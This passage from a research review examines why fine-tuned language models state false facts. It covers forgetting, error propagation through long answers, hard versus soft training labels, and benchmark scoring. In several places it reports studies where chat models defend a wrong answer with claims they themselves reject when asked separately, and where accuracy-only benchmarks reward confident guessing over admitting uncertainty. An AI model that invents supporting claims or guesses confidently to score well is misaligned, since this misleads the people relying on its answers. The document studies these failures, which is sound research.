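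Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a change in the answer scores that all the old facts share. Early in fine-tuning, the model lowers its loss fastest by favoring the half of the answers that the new facts use, whoever the question is about. This hides the first group's answers but leaves the differences between its members intact. When they subtracted the shared change from the scores, the collapse disappeared.

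The recovery depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales each representation to a fixed size. Because that size is fixed, the part that distinguishes one person from another shrinks as the shared part grows. Once the model has learned to tell the new people apart, it needs the distinguishing part, so training reverses much of the shift. The slow decline that follows comes from changes to individual facts, which accumulate without reversing and resemble the interference in the associative-memory account.

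The pattern also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and other details. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and training never removes it, though the two kinds of new fact also differed in other ways. Most of the old facts were still in the model even then, since removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of them. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts.

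Some of the 15 points lost in the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues may therefore also reflect facts that were hidden. Their unknown facts also concerned real things, and recall of the old facts didn't recover. But hiding probably isn't the whole explanation, because they found that the representations of held-out names had moved relative to each other, which a shift shared by all of them would not cause.

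Models often fail to recall facts they have stored, even apart from forgetting in SFT. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

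The text a model has just written can therefore help or hinder its recall of a fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that models often retrieve an answer by first writing down related facts, but that the final answer is more likely to be false when those facts are false.

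## The case that one error leads to the next

If a fine-tuned model wrongly writes that Ilse Marrow was born in Leeds, every later token in the biography depends partly on that sentence. Overconfidence, guessing or forgetting could explain the wrong birthplace, while error propagation, also called snowballing, would explain why the model then gets the school and the newspaper wrong too.

### Many errors or spreading errors

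A long answer will probably contain an error even if no error leads to another. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. An answer with 20 claims has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of being entirely correct. That low chance is not evidence that errors build up, because on average only one of the 20 claims is wrong, and expected factual precision is 95% at any length.

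For errors to propagate, a claim must be more likely to be wrong after an error than after a correct claim. The table adds two invented cases where this happens. In one, a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, which rises to 50% if the claim just before it was wrong. In the other, every claim after the first error is wrong.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are correct | Precision if errors are independent | Precision if the risk is 50% after an error | Precision if the model never recovers |
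|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 91% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% | 19% |

The chance of a perfect answer depends only on what happens before the first error, so it is the same in all three cases and can't show whether errors spread. The table also shows that propagation does limited harm if the model soon recovers, since precision then settles at about 91%.

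Errors can also cluster without causing one another. Suppose a model gets 1% of its claims wrong for half of its subjects and 50% wrong for the more obscure half, and that errors within each answer are independent. Overall, about a quarter of its claims are wrong, but 49% of the claims that follow a wrong one are also wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that unsupported claims tend to follow one another, and for this reason it repeats the comparison within answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. A more direct test is to change the earlier text and see what the model writes next.

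### Exposure bias and its history

During fine-tuning, the model learns to continue correct text, but during generation it continues its own text, which may contain errors. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is a reason to expect one error to lead to another. No training example shows what a good writer would do after wrongly writing "born in Leeds".

Robotics researchers had the same problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. A car that learns from a good driver gets all its training near the middle of the road, so after one bad turn it may not know how to steer back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting errors that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret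 Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where *J* is the total expected cost over *T* steps, π\* is the expert and π is the learner. The learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of *ε*, measured in situations that the expert reaches. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1.

The square arises because an error can occur at any of *T* steps and spoil up to *T* steps. In the case without recovery above, the expected number of errors is roughly *εT*²/2 as long as *εT* is small, so doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples the errors. But this is a worst case. With 20 claims and an error rate of 5%, the *εT*² bound is 20 errors, which allows every claim to be wrong.

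Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterward. Here *ε* must be the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, trains the learner on those situations. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation that comes up with the right action, and the learner is retrained on all the labels collected so far. For biographies, the equivalent would be to have a writer continue the model's own drafts, including the one that begins in Leeds.

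*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) tested a less demanding remedy for text. At each position, training randomly gives the network either the correct previous token or one that it predicted, and the share of predicted tokens rises over time. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. When the network received only its own tokens from the start, the score fell to 11.2. Using random tokens instead of predicted ones gave 29.2, so some of the gain may not come from practice at handling mistakes.

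Scheduled sampling replaces some earlier words with the model's own but leaves the later targets unchanged. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) illustrates this flaw with the target "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. In the Marrow biography, the method could replace "Kelderby" with "Leeds" and still train the model to write "Kelderby Grammar School" in the next sentence. The paper, which also defined exposure bias, proposed scoring whole generated sequences instead.

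More recent theory makes the quadratic growth look less inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the older analysis counts wrong choices at single steps, whereas cross-entropy depends on the probability of the whole answer. Lowering it therefore brings the model closer to the expert's distribution over whole answers, and a model that matched that distribution exactly would never drift into unfamiliar text. They prove that the gap between model and expert need not grow with length under three conditions: the model can represent the expert's behavior exactly, the total score has a fixed range, and the complexity of what the model must learn doesn't increase with length.

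The guarantee can fail when the model cannot represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions over whole answers are the same. They show that the trained model's error can be about *T* times that of the best model available, and that no objective made up of separate losses for each token avoids a factor of this order in the worst case. They note that in robotics this mismatch can arise because the expert has information the learner lacks. Similarly, a biographer who has looked up Marrow's birthplace has information the model lacks.

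Both theorems cover training on hard labels, and whether errors grow with length depends on whether the model can match the writer. The theory therefore supports the argument about unknown targets more than the one about hard labels. But it measures how far the model is from the writer's distribution, not how many of its claims are true.

### Exposure bias in generated text and translation

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tested whether errors accumulate as a language model generates text. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia collection as a stand-in for a perfect model. At each position, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed after real text and after generated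 text.

Total error grew almost with the square of length, whereas it would have grown in proportion to length if errors didn't accumulate. The excess over proportional growth was 61% when the system always took the most likely token and 39% when it sampled from the model's probabilities. Flattening those probabilities before sampling reduced the excess to 25%. These figures are small compared with the worst case, in which the total could be hundreds of times larger for passages of this length.

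These results are also weak evidence about factual accuracy, because less accumulated error by this measure doesn't mean fewer false statements. When GPT-2 always took the most likely token, it tended to repeat itself, and one continuation repeatedly stated that the British and the Americans broke a blockade on 23 December. The flattened sampling had the least excess error, yet its sample continuation included a made-up arrest of General Grant at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

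Wang and Sennrich (2020) address hallucination more directly in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German–English translation models on medical texts and tested them on other material, such as laws, film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated a verse telling believers not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

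To find out why, they compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar material, the correct translation had a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely. Once a translation had begun with the wrong words, the source text did little to correct it.

Wang and Sennrich then trained the model further with minimum risk training, in which it generates several translations and learns to favor those closer to the reference. This avoids exposure bias because the model learns from its own output.

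| Hallucinations on unfamiliar material | Ordinary training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard labels | 35% | 29% |
| Smoothed labels | 33% | 26% |

Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations, and some of that reduction may come from rewarding good translations rather than from the change of context. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can't be the main cause here. Label smoothing barely changed the number of hallucinations, although it improved the translations in other ways. On medical texts, which the model had trained on extensively, only 1–2% of translations were hallucinations.

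### How one false claim could produce another

Researchers have proposed three routes by which an error might spread. They predict different kinds of later error.

One way an error can lead to the next is logical dependence. If a text falsely states that Marrow was born in Leeds, it is reasonable to infer that Marrow attended Leeds Grammar School. If this explains the later errors, they should fit the earlier one, and correcting the birthplace should correct the school.

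One error can also lead to another when a model continues its text consistently. Most texts don't contradict themselves, and an explanation usually supports the answer before it. A model that has wrongly answered "Yes" may therefore give reasons for "yes", including some it would reject if asked about them separately.

The last is unfamiliar context, the danger that concerned Bengio and colleagues. A mistake can leave the model with text unlike anything in its training, which makes all its predictions worse. The later errors then need not be related to the first. This fits GPT-2's repetitive loops better than it fits false biographies, because a fluent false statement often looks just like the training data. Many real biographies, for example, say that someone was born in Leeds.

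### Claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the first direct demonstration that chat models support a wrong answer with claims they otherwise reject. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps:

- Is a certain number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
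- Did a certain US state ever have a senator who attended a certain college? The right answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, is there a route from one city to another? The right answer was again always no.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning, and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues extracted such claims and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. When they asked GPT-4 whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no.

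In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added Llama-2-70B-chat and tested newer versions of the OpenAI models. These are averages over the three sets:

| Model | Wrong answers | False justifications that the model rejected separately |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 60.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 88.6% | 90.7% |
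| GPT-4, March 2024 | 75.9% | 93.4% |

The error rates are high partly because every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model strongly biased toward the other answer gets nearly all of them wrong. In March 2024, GPT-4 missed 98.8% of the primes, far more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A preference for "no" could also inflate the rejection rate for primes, because "no" is the right reply to a question about a false factor. It can't explain the flight results, because the models wrongly said yes to the original question and then correctly said no when asked about one of the flights in their own route. In spring 2023, GPT-4 rejected 94% of its false routes in this way. Ignorance doesn't explain those errors, so they are good evidence for the consistency explanation.

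Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the share of wrong answers from 60.1% to 9.4% for GPT-3.5 and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. This suggests that committing to an answer early caused many of the errors, although writing out the steps also lets a model do more computation before answering. The prompt didn't help Llama-2-70B-chat. On harder questions that combined three problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still got more than half wrong with the prompt, and over 65% of those errors snowballed. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference for any of the models.

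*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separates the two causes in a similar way. Some questions got wrong answers only in what the paper calls a snowballing setting, while others also got wrong answers outside it.

### A stricter test on models from 2026

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, adapted Zhang and colleagues' design to add a test the original lacked. They changed what the model stated first to see whether what followed changed with it. They put 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built at least one claim on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue.

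Replacing an error with the correct fact lowered the share of answers with a further error from 92.5% to 48.1%. The share fell for all three models, including Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons in writing before it answers. This drop is weaker evidence of propagation than it looks, because replacing the error with a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the 97 answers that the models continued after both replacements, 45% had further errors after the correct fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

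Logical dependence alone doesn't predict this. If Marrow's biography said York instead of Leeds, the school should move to York too and still be wrong. Sadi and colleagues suggest two explanations that their experiment can't distinguish. Any replacement may break a chain of elaboration that the original error supported, or some of the later claims may have been independent inventions that a new continuation happened not to repeat. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers kept only answers that already had claims built on the error, so almost any rewrite would probably have contained fewer such claims.

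The models also lacked the knowledge to answer the questions. When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again on its own, only 2 of the 111 answers were right. Their experiment neither reproduces nor refutes Zhang and colleagues' finding that models support an error with claims they can identify as false, because obscure questions leave little knowledge for an early error to override. A closer replication would use questions that each model can answer correctly when they are asked separately.

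### What hard labels might add

None of these experiments compared models trained on hard and soft labels to measure whether a false fact led to more false facts. The claim that hard-label SFT makes one error more likely to lead to another is therefore an inference, and that inference differs for each route.

Hard labels may strengthen logical dependence, judging from the second sentence of the Marrow biography. With "Kelderby" already in the context, a hard label pushes the probability of "Kelderby" in the school's name toward 1. The model may learn to name a school after whatever birthplace it has just written, so a wrong birthplace would more reliably lead to a wrong school.

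Stronger dependence can still make answers more accurate. In the earlier example, a model that sampled a birthplace was right 34.5% of the time. Suppose the model has no other information about the school, and any school outside the stated birthplace is wrong. If training raises the chance that it puts the school in that town from 60% to 95%, the share of correct schools rises from about 21% to 33%, even though errors spread more. The dependence does harm if the model could have given the correct school without relying on the birthplace, but now picks one to match the birthplace instead.

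A model may stay consistent with its earlier errors because its training answers leave out corrections. Zhang and colleagues note that people correct their drafts before publishing, so finished text rarely shows a writer taking back a mistake. Training with hard labels on answers that never contain "Wait" or "Actually, no" lowers the probability of those tokens at every position.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports the part of this argument about missing examples of self-correction. It found that 14 open models failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from someone else. Models whose training included few corrections rarely began one. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3%, so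 the models still had the ability. But soft labels from a teacher that seldom corrects itself would lower the probability of tokens such as "Wait" almost as much as hard labels do, so adding corrections to the training answers would probably matter more than softening the labels.

In unfamiliar context, hard labels may make the model overconfident. Sampling from an overconfident model is more like always taking the most likely token, which gave more excess error in Arora and colleagues' experiment. But in the translation results, smoothed labels barely reduced hallucination on unfamiliar material, which is evidence against a large effect.

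Models may also rely heavily on earlier text even before SFT. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among 30 true ones and asked base models about it. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood 95.5% of the time, even though it had learned most of the facts. The prompt included examples instructing the models to answer only from the text, so this figure doesn't measure how often they would follow their own errors. Still, the result shows that a false sentence can override what a base model has learned, so SFT could make this tendency matter without creating it.

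## Whether the hardness of the labels or their content raises factual errors

An error can spread through an answer only once the model has made it. Overconfidence, guessing and forgetting are competing explanations of that first error. They lead to different predictions about which facts suffer, and about what would happen if researchers softened the labels but kept the same training answers:

| Explanation | Facts the base model knew | Facts it never knew | Softer labels on the same answers |
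|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels cause overconfidence | Mostly still right, but with too much confidence in the wrong answers | Wrong answers get high probabilities | Less overconfidence, whatever the answers contain |
| Unknown targets teach guessing | Little change | More false claims and fewer refusals | Little change, unless the labels favor refusals |
| New facts damage old ones | Some are lost, especially those that resemble the new facts | No prediction, since there is nothing to lose | Fewer losses if the labels come from an earlier copy of the model |

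The last column would separate the explanations best, but researchers have mostly changed the content of the answers instead.

### Changing the content and keeping the labels hard

Becker and colleagues ran the most direct test of how label content affects factual errors in long answers. They made three versions of one training set, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers, 302 refusals and ordinary hard labels. The first version kept only factual claims classified as known for Qwen3-4B-Base, the second kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown ones. All three kept statements that required no factual knowledge.

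They then tested the fine-tuned models on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, a set of 500 real-world entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Test | Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies | 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| | 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| | 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| WildHalu | 100% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% |
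| | 50% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% |
| | 0% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% |

All three models were trained on hard labels, so hardness alone can't explain the differences between them, though it may still contribute. Training on a hard label changes the model most when the model gave that token a low probability. Unknown claims probably contain more of these tokens, so the harm could require both hard labels and unknown content.

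The model trained only on known claims (the 100% model) was more accurate partly because it made fewer claims in its biographies. Dividing the number of supported claims by the share of claims that were supported gives each model's total. By this calculation, the 50% model made about 5,600 more claims than the 100% model, and about 28% of the extra claims were supported.

Refusals could even account for the whole gap in the biographies. The 100% model refused 201 more people than the 50% model. If the 50% model had also refused 201 more people, and only 22% of its claims about them were supported, its supported share for everyone else would have been 51.8%, the same as the 100% model's. That 22% is plausible for the most obscure two-fifths of the people, given an overall average of 39.5%.

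Becker and colleagues came closer to holding refusals constant in another comparison. They trained two models on data with 100 refusals each, but used different rules for removing unknown claims. Under the lenient rule, they kept a claim that the base model sometimes contradicted, as long as the model also confirmed it often enough. Under the strict rule, they removed a claim if the model contradicted it even once. The two models refused almost the same number of biographies (38 and 40), but the supported share was 43.2% with the lenient rule and 49.3% with the strict one. The stricter model also wrote shorter biographies, with about 12 claims each instead of 19. So the content of the training answers seems to affect how much a model says about a person as well as whether it answers at all.

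### Why half unknown was about as bad as all unknown

The 50% and 0% models had almost the same supported share on both tests. One likely reason is how Becker and colleagues built the training sets. They kept as many factual claims from each answer as the required mixture allowed. An answer with six known and two unknown claims would keep the six known claims in the all-known set, two of each kind in the 50% set, and the two unknown claims in the 0% set. The 50% and 0% versions of this answer contain the same number of unknown claims.

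Most answers probably followed this pattern, because the base model knew about four-fifths of the factual claims in the full dataset. If the harm depends on the number of unknown claims and not on their share, the two models should do about equally badly. This explanation also fits the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who found more harm with a larger share of unknown facts. Their training sets were all the same size, so a larger share also meant a larger number.

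The refusals in the training data suggest another reason. In the known-only version, the model could learn a consistent rule of stating what it knows and otherwise declining. The other two versions contained many answers that broke this rule. Becker and colleagues tested the models on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented concepts. The known-only model best balanced refusing unanswerable questions with answering the rest. On the two parts of the test that use invented words or concepts, the other two models refused about as many unanswerable questions as a model with standard SFT, but a larger share of their refusals were mistaken.

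Becker and colleagues didn't control the length of the training answers, which averaged 16.5 claims in the known-only version, 13.8 in the mixed version and 12.6 in the unknown-only version. Length is unlikely to explain the known-only model's advantage, since training on shorter answers should, if anything, make a model say less and so make fewer errors. But it could hide a difference between the mixed and unknown-only models. On WildHalu, the unknown-only model wrote about 12 claims per answer and the mixed model about 16, so the unknown-only model's shorter answers may have offset the effect of worse training content.

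The experiment used one base model and one dataset. The test for known claims also misclassifies some claims, so the known-only version contains some unknown claims and the unknown-only version contains some known ones. These errors would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

### How guessing and forgetting can both be right

Kaplan and colleagues took their results with random identifiers as evidence against a general habit of guessing. Becker and colleagues found that unknown targets made a model refuse less often and make more false claims. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known before fine-tuning. Many of the people in the biographies were obscure, and the base model had probably never learned much about them.

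A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose a biography calls for *n*<sub>K</sub> facts that the base model knew and *n*<sub>U</sub> that it didn't. Fine-tuning makes the model get a share *f* of the known facts wrong. It states a share *a* of the unknown facts anyway, and each such guess is right with probability *g*. The expected number of false claims is

$$n_K f + n_U\,a\,(1-g).$$

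Kaplan and colleagues measure *f*, while a change in refusals or in the amount of detail affects *a*. This example uses *f* = 0.15, in line with the 15-point drop in their main experiment, and invented values of 0.75 for *a* and 0.2 for *g*. For a famous person with 18 known facts and 2 unknown ones, forgetting causes 2.7 errors and guessing causes 1.2. For an obscure person with 2 known and 18 unknown, forgetting causes 0.3 errors and guessing causes 10.8.

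A test on obscure people will therefore mostly detect guessing, and a test on well-known facts can only detect forgetting. The total number of false claims doesn't distinguish between the two. Removing unknown claims from the training answers should reduce both kinds of error, so some of the extra errors Becker and colleagues found may have been about facts the base model had known.

### The objection that fine-tuning is not the root

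A more basic objection is that hallucinations begin before fine-tuning. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace them to pretraining on rare facts and to scoring that rewards guesses. The paper develops the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They begin by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to tell valid statements from errors. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. In an imagined test, half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. To use a language model as the classifier, count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If this gives the wrong verdict on a share err<sub>iiv</sub> of the items (the letters stand for "is it valid"), the rate at which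 the model generates errors satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- When the classifier accepts a false text, the model must generate that text with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.
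- When the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|. If the model is calibrated, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability as in the training data. False texts must take up the rest.

*δ* measures how far the model departs from this kind of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them. Cross-entropy training should keep *δ* small, because a simple rescaling would lower the loss if *δ* were large.

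Ilse Marrow's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years and the option of saying "I don't know". A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum generation error rate of 99.7%, which is also the model's actual error rate.

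### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data alone. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*. If 20% of a billion examples about birthdays concern a person who appears only once, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time.

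The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a new question is about an arbitrary fact, the model can only guess.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version without prompts or refusals. They also found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, yet models have often invented such references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database.

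Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. In their analysis, the chance that a training example contains such an admission is fixed in advance for each question and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found in a control experiment that randomly placed refusals didn't teach a model when to refuse.

### Scores that reward guessing

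The other half of the objection is that most benchmarks reward guessing, which explains why later training hasn't solved the problem. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

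A penalty for errors changes the incentive, as it did in the RL experiments by Kang and colleagues. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and a refusal scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right is above *t*.

Kalai and colleagues showed how ordinary scoring can count against a method that reduces hallucination. They had GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold its answer if the two attempts disagreed. Right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more reliable version lower. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, with or without a penalty, a similar check improved the scores of all four models they tested.

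### What comparisons from one base model can answer

Pretraining can't explain differences between models that started from the same base model. Becker and colleagues trained three models that had seen the same rare facts in pretraining, yet the share of supported claims in their biographies ranged from 39.1% to 51.8%. Kaplan and colleagues also started from one model, which forgot far more when its training data included unknown facts. Leaderboards can't explain these gaps either, because the researchers chose the training data themselves and reported all the results.

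The bound also applies only to calibrated models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of the text that people write. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, but fine-tuning can still change how the model behaves when it lacks a fact.

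The mathematics even supports the guessing explanation if we apply it to SFT, although Kalai and colleagues don't do so. Most facts in a fine-tuning dataset appear in only one answer, so *s* would be close to 1 if every answer confidently stated a fact that the base model lacks. A model that learned to imitate those answers perfectly would be wrong about nearly every new person of the same kind. Replacing the answers with refusals would lower *s*, since only prompts with a real answer count toward it.

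This argument also complicates the case against hard labels. Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with the statistics of the training text. If a model must depart from those statistics to avoid errors, better calibration of this kind won't necessarily make its answers more accurate. But such a model could still give reliable estimates of whether its answers are true.

### What preference and reinforcement training change

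Developers usually continue training after SFT, and this can change how a model handles gaps in its knowledge. Becker and colleagues compared three public checkpoints of OLMo 3 Instruct, a 7B model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first had gone through only SFT, the second through SFT and DPO, and the third through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The figures for unsupported claims in the table are calculated from the other figures.

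| OLMo 3 checkpoint, 500 biographies | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| After RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |

Unsupported claims fell by more than half between the first checkpoint and the last, while supported claims rose slightly. The DPO model answered 191 fewer prompts than the SFT model but wrote about 600 more supported claims. The SFT model probably contained some of those facts but left them out. The DPO data may also have taught the model others.

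The change was mainly in biographies. On WildHalu the supported share was 77.9% after SFT, 76.6% after DPO and 78.5% after RLVR, and refusals rose only from 7 to 29. The later stages seem to have taught the model to decline questions about obscure people more than to describe other subjects accurately. The stages also used different data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the training method or the examples made the difference. DPO doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with search results, and the model became much less accurate.

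Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found much less benefit from later training. They applied five factuality methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found hardly any significant gains over the original model. Each method began with its own SFT stage, and the preference or reinforcement stage that followed barely changed the result. Their starting model had already been through preference training, so it may have had less room to improve than OLMo's SFT checkpoint. They also trained only small added matrices, and in at least one case used far fewer steps than the method's original paper.

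### An experiment that would separate labels from content

None of these studies varied both the labels and the content and then scored long answers. Such an experiment would need four training sets, and existing results fill only part of the grid:

| Training answers | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Known claims only | Becker and colleagues: 51.8% of claims in biographies supported. Kaplan and colleagues: 95.8% of held-out known facts kept | No result on long answers |
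| Unknown claims included | Becker and colleagues: 39.1–39.5% of claims supported. Kaplan and colleagues: 78.0% of known facts kept | Kaplan and colleagues: 90.8% of known facts kept, in short answers only |

Nguyen and colleagues also trained with soft labels, but they tested summaries and didn't separate known from unknown facts.

All four models should start from the same base model and use the same prompts and number of refusals. Their training answers should contain equal numbers of claims. If an answer has six known and two unknown claims, for example, researchers could keep two of the known claims in one version and both unknown claims in the other.

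The soft labels could come from an earlier copy of the same model, as in self-distillation, so that they add no knowledge from a larger teacher. Since such labels also slow the learning of new facts, researchers should compare the hard-label and soft-label models both after equal amounts of training and after they have learned equal numbers of unknown facts. Otherwise soft labels might seem safer only because the model had learned less.

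Let *E* be the average number of false claims per answer. The key quantity is the interaction between labels and content:

$$I = \big(E_{\text{unknown, hard}} - E_{\text{unknown, soft}}\big) - \big(E_{\text{known, hard}} - E_{\text{known, soft}}\big).$$

*I* is close to zero if hard labels raise errors equally whatever their content, because softening them then reduces errors equally in both rows. It is also close to zero if only the content matters, because softening then changes little in either row. A large positive *I* would mean that most of the errors hard labels add occur when the targets are unknown.

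The scoring needs as much care as the training. Amatya and colleagues found that common measures give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. Excluding those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers. Switching the judge model or the source of evidence also changed the scores more than any training method did. The researchers should therefore use one judge and one source of evidence throughout, check each claim for relevance and train each model several times. They should report supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals separately, and also compare the four models on the people they all describe.

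Researchers should also test in advance which facts about each person the base model states correctly. New errors about those facts would suggest forgetting, and more false claims about the other facts would suggest guessing. To detect overconfidence, they could generate each biography twice, once by always taking the most likely token and once by sampling. If soft labels reduced errors only in the sampled biographies, overconfidence would be the likely cause of those errors.

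## Whether errors spread through long answers in practice

Even complete counts from such an experiment would not show whether a model's first false claim caused the later ones. Two studies have examined this in long answers and reached opposite conclusions, although their measurements are more similar. Zhao and colleagues found that an error in one of GPT-4o's biographies has only a weak and brief effect on what follows. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Kushal Chakrabarti concluded that false claims lead to more false claims, and that the problem grows with model size.

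### Length and accuracy in GPT-4o's biographies

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and about 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

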